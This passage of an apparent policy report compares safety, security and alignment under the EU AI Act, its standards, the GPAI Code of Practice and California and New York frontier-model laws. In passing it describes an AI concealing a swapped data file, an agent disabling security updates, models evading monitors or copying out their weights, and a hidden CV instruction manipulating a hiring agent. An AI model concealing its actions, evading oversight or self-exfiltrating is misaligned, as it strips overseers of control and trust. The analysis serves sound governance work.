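Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning changes. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers think a model picks up many "personas" from its original training, and that bad examples strengthen a toxic one. They could reverse the effect with more fine-tuning. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* gives a milder interpretation. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model said it would make kindness mandatory and set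 up "empathy centers". This answer is hardly sinister, although the original GPT-4o would not have given it.

The effect also responds to features of the data unrelated to values. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice took effect too, so a developer who had stopped after the first result would have wrongly believed the model was resistant.

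For a buyer or regulator, the most useful finding is that security tests can miss misalignment. Betley's code-trained model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, yet it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Rao and colleagues ran a standard jailbreak test on their misaligned model and saw no strong sign of a problem. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions. Domingues and colleagues found that answers to requests for dangerous content became far worse in Ministral, with a score of 0.643, but hardly changed in Gemma-4-31B, at 0.032. A jailbreak test might therefore catch the problem in one model and miss it in another.

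Some fixes for misalignment make it harder to detect. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which models given common fixes passed standard tests and misbehaved only when a prompt contained certain cues. This resembles a backdoor, the security term for hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, although nobody deliberately put it there.

### The model as an insider

Some government bodies count misalignment as a security risk. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists three kinds of risk: attacks through hostile data, models with intentional backdoors, and "uncompromised models" that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The last kind includes models that pursue misaligned objectives. NIST's website says that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This approach defines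 security by what is harmed and doesn't require an adversary.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise lists "behaviour risks" alongside the risks of excessive access. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes an example from the guidance, in which an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent does this without an attacker's involvement, but it makes the system easier to break into.

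The argument for this approach draws on how organisations already deal with insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who might abuse it. A bank can limit how much money a clerk can move alone, keep records and require a second signature. These controls work whether the clerk is corrupt, careless or under someone else's influence. The same should hold for an AI agent. Rescorla advises organisations to treat the model inside an agent as "maximally malicious". This assumption covers a dishonest model provider, a mistake by the model and an attack through hostile text. The damage then depends mainly on what the agent is permitted to do.

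Security specialists seem broadly willing to take on misalignment. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement among NIST's respondents that established cybersecurity principles still apply to AI agents but need adapting.

The comparison with an insider holds better if a misaligned model adapts to the controls. The agent in the gym case found a shortcut, but there is no evidence that it tried to avoid detection, and ordinary limits on access would probably have stopped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like a dishonest employee in some simulated workplace runs, where it swapped a data file and hid the change. Planning for the worst makes sense in both cases, but only concealment makes it necessary to ask whether the agent could also defeat the monitoring.

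More fundamentally, insider controls address only misalignment that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. A refund agent that wrongly refuses claims from customers who seldom complain damages none of these, and the shop can't remove the agent's power to refuse claims because its job requires it.

### Joint management with separate objectives

Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security together but to state an objective for each. One reason is that the two need different skills. Security specialists need to think like attackers. Safety work deals more directly with the harm a system could do in society, and often needs people who understand the setting where the system operates.

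The goals of safety and security can also conflict, because safety work usually tries to minimise the average loss, while security work tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause. For example, training a model on hostile inputs can make it more resistant to attack but less accurate on normal inputs.

In the shop, suppose agent C loses an average of £1 per claim through honest mistakes, but a fraudster who finds its weak point can take up to £5,000. Agent D was trained to resist fraud, which made it worse at handling ordinary claims. It loses an average of £3 per claim through honest mistakes, but no fraudster can take more than £200. With 50,000 claims a year, honest mistakes cost £50,000 with C and £150,000 with D. If every fraudster takes the maximum, D becomes the cheaper agent once there are 21 frauds a year. A single score for "safety and security" would not show that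 the choice between them depends on the amount of fraud.

A focus on safety has also pushed out security before. Qi and colleagues point out that US medical device makers already had to follow risk-management rules for safety when the Food and Drug Administration issued separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014. Congress added legal requirements in 2022. Qi and colleagues also counted 299 uses of "safety" in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and five of "security", and none of those five referred to attacks on AI. Word counts are a crude measure, but the researchers also found that reports on large language models seldom discussed such attacks systematically.

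People who want to keep the two fields further apart can cite much of the same evidence. If the skills, methods and measures of success all differ, a joint programme may leave one group judging work it doesn't understand. But in the poisoning case, complete separation could leave part of the problem unaddressed. A security team could investigate who tampered with the data and never test what the model had learned from it, while an alignment team could retrain the model on data that the attacker still controlled. Rescorla avoids this by keeping the definitions separate while recommending defences that work against both causes. That arrangement is more workable, provided someone also checks for harm an agent can do within its permissions.

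Whether there was an adversary can also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under US law, where liability for AI is still unsettled. A company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable if the model failed and hurt someone. If a company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. A developer facing a claim would therefore have a reason to describe a failure as an attack, even if the model had been easy to manipulate.

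## Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also separates accidents from attacks. It uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" to mean resilience to interference by outsiders. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have both, along with accuracy.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It may be a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or a safety component of one. Or its provider, the organisation that puts it on the market or into service under its own name, may intend it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Recruitment falls within one of these areas, but refunds do not. If the shop from the earlier examples used its refund agent to screen job applications,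 the agent would become high-risk, and the shop would count as its provider because it had changed the agent's purpose. The original supplier would have to tell the shop about the agent's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, the dates listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

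### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article, whose first paragraph requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance "in those respects" throughout the system's lifecycle. Bundling the three properties is fairly harmless here because each needs its own appropriate level, so a provider can't make up for weak cybersecurity with high accuracy.

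Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13, on transparency, adds robustness and cybersecurity, so a buyer should be able to find information on all three.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The paragraph suggests backups and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data for later decisions.

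Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness in paragraph 4 and cybersecurity in paragraph 5. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that both requirements concern disruptions to a system's performance, but that robustness covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers intentional ones. Suppose an applicant hides white text in her CV that tells an AI hiring agent to rank her first. This is an attack, so paragraph 5 applies. Another applicant downloads a free CV template that still contains invisible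 text from its previous user, and the agent misreads his application as a result. Much the same weakness caused both failures, but paragraph 4 applies to the second because nobody attacked the agent.

Nolte and colleagues also identify two problems with the wording. One is that paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. A second model that checked every rejected application would probably make the recruitment agent more resilient. The shop should arguably add one under paragraph 4, but under paragraph 1 it could reply that the existing level is appropriate and the extra model too expensive.

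The other problem is the phrase "model flaws". The other items listed in paragraph 5 are attacks, but a flaw can exist without an attacker. If the phrase covered every defect in a model, paragraph 5 would overlap with much of paragraph 4. It fits the paragraph better to read "model flaws" as flaws that an outsider could exploit.

### How the drafters separated robustness from cybersecurity

Nolte and colleagues trace the separation through a series of policy documents. In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which listed seven requirements. One, "technical robustness and safety", included resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The group also wanted systems to "reliably behave as intended", which is closer to describing alignment than anything in Article 15.

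The Commission's 2020 White Paper shortened the name to "robustness and accuracy" but still included resilience to attack. The Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021 made cybersecurity a separate requirement, but its recital on technical robustness still mentioned malicious actions as well as errors and faults. Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

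The equivalent passage in the final Act no longer mentions malicious actions. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes undesirable behaviour to limitations in the system or its environment, such as errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations. Recital 27 keeps the older meaning. It repeats the seven requirements of 2019 as non-binding principles, and its description of "technical robustness and safety" includes resilience against attempts to alter a system so that third parties can use it unlawfully.

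"Technical robustness" covers resilience to both faults and attacks in Recital 27 but has a narrower meaning in Recital 75. This difference is unlikely to mislead a court, because Article 15 addresses robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. It could mislead a company that takes its internal definitions from Recital 27 and then treats a passed security test as proof of robustness.

### A single concept in the Cybersecurity Act

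Nolte and colleagues argue that the AI Act "artificially splits" a concept that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 treats as one. The 2019 act defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt those systems, so it doesn't require an adversary. A burst pipe above the server room could qualify. Under the AI Act, the same pipe would be a matter of robustness, because the problem arises in the system's environment.

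The split between paragraphs 4 and 5 is hard to apply when nobody knows what caused a failure, as can happen with corrupted training data. Paragraph 4 applies if a clerk mistyped the shop's staff records, but paragraph 5 applies if a rival planted false ones.

The shop has to satisfy both paragraphs anyway, so the legal label affects its duties less than the word "artificially" suggests. The split is also useful because accidents and attacks need different tests. With a single requirement, a provider could more easily run only one kind of test and claim to have covered both.

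### Robustness of what, and to what?

Article 15 neither defines robustness nor sets thresholds for it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a general definition would not be enough, because robustness depends on two choices: which aspect of performance should remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). These choices depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

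Two medical studies used the same broad type of model. One tested a model that detects kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a model to recognise signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked on a different population. Tamponi and colleagues count both as robustness assessments, as machine-learning researchers usually do. Under Article 15, however, the tuberculosis study would be evidence of robustness, while the kidney study would be evidence of cybersecurity, because paragraph 5 lists inputs designed to cause mistakes. An engineer who labels an attack test "adversarial robustness" could easily file it under the wrong paragraph.

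Tamponi and colleagues worry that standards written for every sector at once will be so open to interpretation that providers comply only superficially. They recommend more specific standards for each field, linked to a shared collection of tests that experts keep up to date.

The shop could require the recruitment agent's overall accuracy to stay stable when applications contain spelling mistakes. It could also require the agent to shortlist the same share of suitable applicants whether or not they had taken time off to raise children. Both requirements seem compatible with Article 15, but the shop would learn very different things about the agent from each.

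### A recruitment agent with the wrong objective

Suppose the shop wants to hire people who will do the job well. It trains the agent on staff records that show who stayed for at least two years, and the agent learns to reject anyone with a gap in employment. This excludes many parents returning to work.

The shop tests the agent on 1,000 old applications that experienced managers have marked as suitable or unsuitable. The agent judges 912 (96%) of the 950 applications without a career gap correctly. It rejects all 50 applications with a gap, which is wrong for the 30 suitable applicants and right for the other 20. Its accuracy is (912 + 20) / 1,000, or 93.2%, so it passes if the shop's target is 90%.

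The agent also handles misspellings and unusual file formats, ignores hidden instructions, and makes the same decisions every month. Based on these tests, the shop could reasonably report that the agent is accurate, robust, secure and consistent, even though it has rejected every suitable applicant with a career gap.

The first of three arguments for reading Article 15 more broadly relies on the word "faults" in paragraph 4. In the dependability taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a mistake in what a system is told to do is a fault. Recital 75 also supports this reading, because it mentions "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" and biased outputs. But the remedies in paragraph 4 would not help here. A backup copy of the agent would reject the same people, and a rule that the agent follows every day would not trigger a fail-safe that halts it when something unusual happens.

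Another argument relies on the phrase "model flaws" in paragraph 5. A learned preference against applicants with career gaps is a flaw, but no third party is exploiting it.

The last of these depends on the Act's definition of performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. On this view, an agent that pursues something else does not perform, however consistent it is. But the Act defines intended purpose as the *use* that the provider intends. The shop intends the agent to screen applications, and the agent does screen them. Paragraph 1 also requires consistent performance only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

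Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in general. They argue that Article 15 relies on proxies for good performance and never directly requires an agent to behave as people expect. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, and there may not be one when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Consistency has the same weakness, because in practice testers measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

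In their view, robustness suits agents better, but the Act concentrates on technical faults. Changes in an agent's objectives, and goals that it pursues in unintended ways, "remain largely out of scope". The provision on feedback loops covers one way such problems arise. If the shop's agent kept learning from the people it had helped to hire, it would never see how well the rejected parents might have done. But the provision applies only to systems that keep learning after release, and the shop's agent had learned its rule before release.

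### Risk management and human oversight

Article 9 would be more likely to catch the problem. It requires providers to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, including risks that arise when the system is used as intended. This is close to Khlaaf's approach, which starts with the harm a system can do while meeting its requirements. The provider doesn't have to decide first whether the harm comes from a fault, an attack or a wrong objective.

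Discrimination is an obvious risk in recruitment, and Article 10 separately requires providers to examine training data for bias. A competent risk assessment would compare the rejection rates of different groups and find that the agent had rejected all 30 suitable applicants with career gaps. The shop would then have to reduce the risk, probably by retraining the agent, but it wouldn't need to know what objective the agent had learned.

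However, Article 9 protects the people a system might harm, which isn't the same as keeping the system aligned with its owner. If the agent had instead learned to prefer long applications, the shop would hire worse staff but might not infringe anyone's fundamental rights. The agent would be misaligned, but Article 9 would probably not require the shop to do anything about it.

Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a "partial corrective" to Article 15. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. They doubt that this adequately addresses harm that providers do not foresee, especially harm that emerges from an agent's interactions with other people and systems. One of their examples is a study of pricing software at German petrol stations, where algorithms that adapted to one another raised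 margins at drivers' expense. Testing each algorithm separately might not have revealed the problem.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override its decisions and stop it. These powers amount to what ISO/IEC call controllability, and they help only once someone knows that something is wrong.

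A recruiter who sees only the shortlist may never find out what the agent is doing. Everyone on the shortlist looks suitable, and the agent's decisions don't look anomalous because it has behaved the same way since its first day. Oversight would work much better if the recruiter also reviewed a random sample of rejected applications. But if the agent concealed its conduct, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in some simulated workplace runs, even a diligent recruiter might review misleading records.

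### Explicit and implicit objectives

The Act does mention objectives in its definition of an AI system. Article 3 describes a system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. For the recruitment agent, the explicit objective might be to find applicants who will do the job well, while the implicit one is to avoid applicants with career gaps.

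According to Recital 12, a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose of the AI system" in a specific context. The drafters described the gap that alignment researchers worry about, but used it only to decide which systems the Act covers. A system counts as an AI system whether its objective is good or bad. The requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 do not require providers to identify a system's implicit objectives or check that they match its purpose.

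A defender of the Act could say that this omission is sensible. Nobody has a dependable way to read an objective from a trained model, so a legal duty to prove alignment might produce confident assurances with little evidence. Regulators can at least check whether an agent rejects parents unfairly. This is a good reason not to demand proof of alignment, but a weaker reason to leave objectives out of testing altogether, because the shop could compare how its agent treats applications that differ only in a career gap. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 and the accompanying Code of Practice do address loss of control.

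### Certificates that count only for cybersecurity

Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but only to the extent that the document covers them. If the shop's certificate covered data theft but not data poisoning, the shop would still have to show that its agent could resist poisoning.

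The presumption also covers only cybersecurity. Even with a thorough certificate, the shop must separately show that the agent is accurate and robust, that it has managed the risks under Article 9, and that people can oversee the agent under Article 14. Article 42(2) would not support a supplier who offered the certificate as proof that the agent treated parents fairly.

The European Commission's *Recital 77* sets a similar limit for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software products. Providers who meet that law's essential requirements should count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that their EU declaration of conformity demonstrates this, but "without prejudice to the requirements related to robustness and accuracy". The risk assessment should also consider attacks specific to AI and, where relevant, risks to fundamental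 rights.

These safeguards against substituted evidence are unusually clear, but Nolte and colleagues see a conflict between Article 42(2) and the Act's narrow meaning of cybersecurity. The presumption relies on certificates from a law whose definition of cybersecurity also covers accidents. A certificate might therefore include good evidence that the shop's agent can withstand a power cut, but the AI Act treats that as robustness, so Article 42(2) would give the shop no presumption for that part. The shop would have to duplicate some work, which is less serious than letting a security certificate stand in for everything in Article 15.

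Neither provision mentions alignment, and the Act doesn't require it. The Act has no test for whether an agent pursues the right objective, so a customer can't learn this from a certificate of compliance.

### The European standards

Much of what Article 15 means in practice will depend on harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, are writing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers.

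The work has missed its original deadline, which Tamponi and colleagues report was 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced special measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures were meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

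The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists it as not yet harmonised. The text of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines cybersecurity as protecting an AI system against "malicious third parties". This wording comes from Recital 76 and is narrower than Article 15's "unauthorised third parties". A student who broke into the recruitment agent out of curiosity would be unauthorised but not necessarily malicious.

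The draft defines a cybersecurity incident differently, as an event that compromises or could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. This definition does not require a third party. If the agent corrupted its own decision records, and those records counted as an asset, this would be an incident, but preventing it would still fall outside the draft's definition of cybersecurity.

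The draft is careful to keep cybersecurity separate from other properties. Its second principle is that it doesn't replace requirements outside cybersecurity, such as those on data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights. It also covers hidden instructions in documents, which Article 15 doesn't name. Its tests for whether someone could exploit a model or algorithm support the narrower reading of "model flaws".

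The standard for robustness is further behind. Robustness and accuracy were originally to share a draft, prEN 18229-2, for which comments closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a listing from Serbia's standards institute. They are now separate projects, with accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as the subject of Part 2.

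Separate documents should make it harder to mistake accuracy for robustness, but for now the change has left some guidance out of date. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, emphasises prEN 18229-2 as a reference for accuracy and robustness, but a provider who looks up that number may now find a draft about transparency.

The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, was also published for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. The shop would therefore have to decide and justify how large a difference in rejection rates to accept.

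The draft repeats the Act's definition of performance as the ability to achieve an intended purpose, which the provider chooses and sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The agent could perform perfectly by this definition, so an applicant who thinks the shop is looking for the wrong qualities would have to rely on the risk assessment.

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for how a provider organises and documents its work (quality management), and does not directly address any of these properties. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) tells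 consumers that it means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Good procedures can make such systems less likely, for example by making someone responsible for checking rejection rates. But the shop could follow all its procedures and still release an agent that turns away parents, if none of them included the right test.

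## Loss of control in laws on the most capable models

Article 15 covers how well a system performs a given purpose. This approach works poorly for the most capable general-purpose models because they have no single purpose. For these models, legislators have instead named the disasters they want to prevent. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause, so these laws address alignment, or its failure, more directly than product rules do.

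### Recital 110 and Article 55

The EU AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is specific to their advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs who drafted the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties that apply to this class, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website.

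The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists model reliability, fairness and security as separate influences on systemic risk. It also mentions "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This resembles how Lin and colleagues separate security from safety by intent. But the recital doesn't specify whose intent matters, and recitals create no duties.

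RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the duties to evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties mentions alignment. The article specifically requires adversarial testing, which could encourage a provider to treat resistance to jailbreaks as evidence of how a model behaves for honest users. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that this can be a mistake.

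Unlike the requirements for high-risk systems, these duties already apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as their start date for new models and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

### Safety and security mitigations in the Code of Practice

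Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the two subjects in separate commitments. Safety mitigations, under Commitment 5, change or restrict what a model does. Developers might filter its training data, train it to refuse certain requests or limit who can use it. Security mitigations, under Commitment 6, protect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that hold them. Each developer must state which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include a team comparable to ten experienced professionals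 who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

This division is closer to Khlaaf's distinction, which is based on the direction of harm, than to the adversary test. A jailbreak is a deliberate attack, but the Code places resistance to jailbreaks under safety by requiring safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Commitment 6 concerns attacks on the weights and infrastructure. A developer has to satisfy both commitments, so well-guarded weights cannot make up for a model that helps people build weapons.

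The division is harder to draw when the threat comes from the model itself. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by employees. Developers must use sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside their control. The glossary's term "(self-)exfiltration" covers both this and theft, since it refers to a transfer of weights "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Treating the two together is practical because many of the same defences work against both. But a model that copies itself out against its developer's wishes probably has the wrong objective, while theft by a spy doesn't suggest that it does.

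Merging the two also means that one exemption covers both. Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could simply download a better model. But the exemption also removes the specific duty to sandbox the model, even though a fairly weak model with access to its developer's systems could still sabotage them. The developer would have to deal with that risk under Commitment 5.

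### Abilities and tendencies

Every developer that follows the Code must assess loss of control, along with risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and misalignment with human intent or values. The Code therefore treats control as the outcome and alignment as one influence on it. This is sound, because people can still control a misaligned refund agent, and would lose control of an aligned one if its off switch broke.

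Developers must also consider a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). The ability to evade human oversight is a capability. The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" among the propensities, with separate entries for misalignment with human values and "lack of performance reliability". Vulnerability to theft is in another list, which covers a model's configuration and surroundings. Article 15 does not distinguish reliability, security and alignment this clearly.

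The testing duties are less clear. Developers must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a developer could read "and/or" as permission to leave propensities out. Developers must also define risk tiers to help decide whether a model is acceptable. The Code requires them to base these tiers on capabilities but makes propensities optional.

Suppose models E and F are equally able to disable a program that monitors them. In 1,000 realistic tasks, E never disables it and F disables it 30 times. If the tiers depend only on capabilities, both models belong in the same tier.

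Capability tiers are useful because a model's tendency to disable the monitor matters much less if it can't do so. Ability may also be easier to measure than tendency, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Models might hide their abilities too, and the Code requires developers to minimise this risk in their evaluations. But once every leading model can disable the monitor, capability tiers no longer distinguish E from F, even though the difference in their tendencies matters most at that point.

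A developer that ignored F's record would still have difficulty with the rest of the Code. Before releasing a model, the developer must send a report on the model's propensities to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must also specify how the developer intends the model to operate, including which principles take priority and which topics the model should refuse. The AI Office can then compare the model's conduct with the developer's stated intentions. This partly settles whose intentions count, though a model could match its developer's intentions and still work against its users.

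The report must also explain the limits of safety mitigations. One limit the Code mentions is that training on undesirable behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this risk, because its near-perfect record on the blackmail test came after training on similar scenarios.

One shortcut in the Code relies too heavily on capabilities. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one, and skip independent outside evaluation, if three conditions hold. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different ways the risk could arise. And there must be no *known* differences, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. A developer that had barely examined the new model's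 propensities would know of few differences. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but a low score on an ability test is poor evidence of what a model tends to do.

### Definitions in California and New York

California enacted its law on the most capable models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

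New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the original text, and the new definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word.

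Both laws are built around "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
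- evading the control of its developer or user.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control as a risk | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", on a catastrophic scale | Same wording |
| Loss of control as an incident | No separate category; reportable if it leads to a listed harm or breach | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Same wording |
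| Theft of weights as an incident | "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if death or bodily injury results | Same wording |
| Deception that has not yet caused harm | No separate category | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same wording |
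| Deadline for first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours from establishing or reasonably believing that an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

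The fourth kind of incident in both state laws is harm that results from a catastrophic risk.

Unlike the Code's incident categories, the two states' laws list loss of control separately from theft of weights. But they can leave out an escape that must be reported under the Code. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server, and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later. Under the Code, the developer must report this within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, a label that suggests a break-in. Because nobody was hurt, the state laws require a report only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

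The California bill was once broader. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another Assembly analysis describes a proposal to require developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. That ability is central to controllability, but the enacted law doesn't require developers to address it in a transparency report.

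Neither state defines loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose separating it into degrees, and their organisation, Apollo Research, warns that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what the term means. In the state definitions, "evading" control suggests that the model acts to escape, but "loss of control" could also describe a robot that injures someone because a software fault disabled its stop button. That would be a reliability failure, and it could happen even if the model's objectives were good.

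SB 53's opening findings suggest the same, since they mention loss of control among the dangers of "malicious uses and malfunctions". The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) warn of catastrophic risks without naming loss of control. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier" models and developers every year, but it isn't required to review what counts as a critical safety incident.

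Both laws separate security from loss of control more clearly in the documents that large developers must publish. A developer's framework must address cybersecurity for unreleased weights and, as a separate item, risks from a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York, a developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

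The public sees little of this reporting. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries. A coalition of advocacy groups complains, in a letter to the US Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Officials could learn of more of these incidents under the states' rules, but outsiders would still struggle to check whether a company had classified an incident correctly.

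### Proposals before Congress

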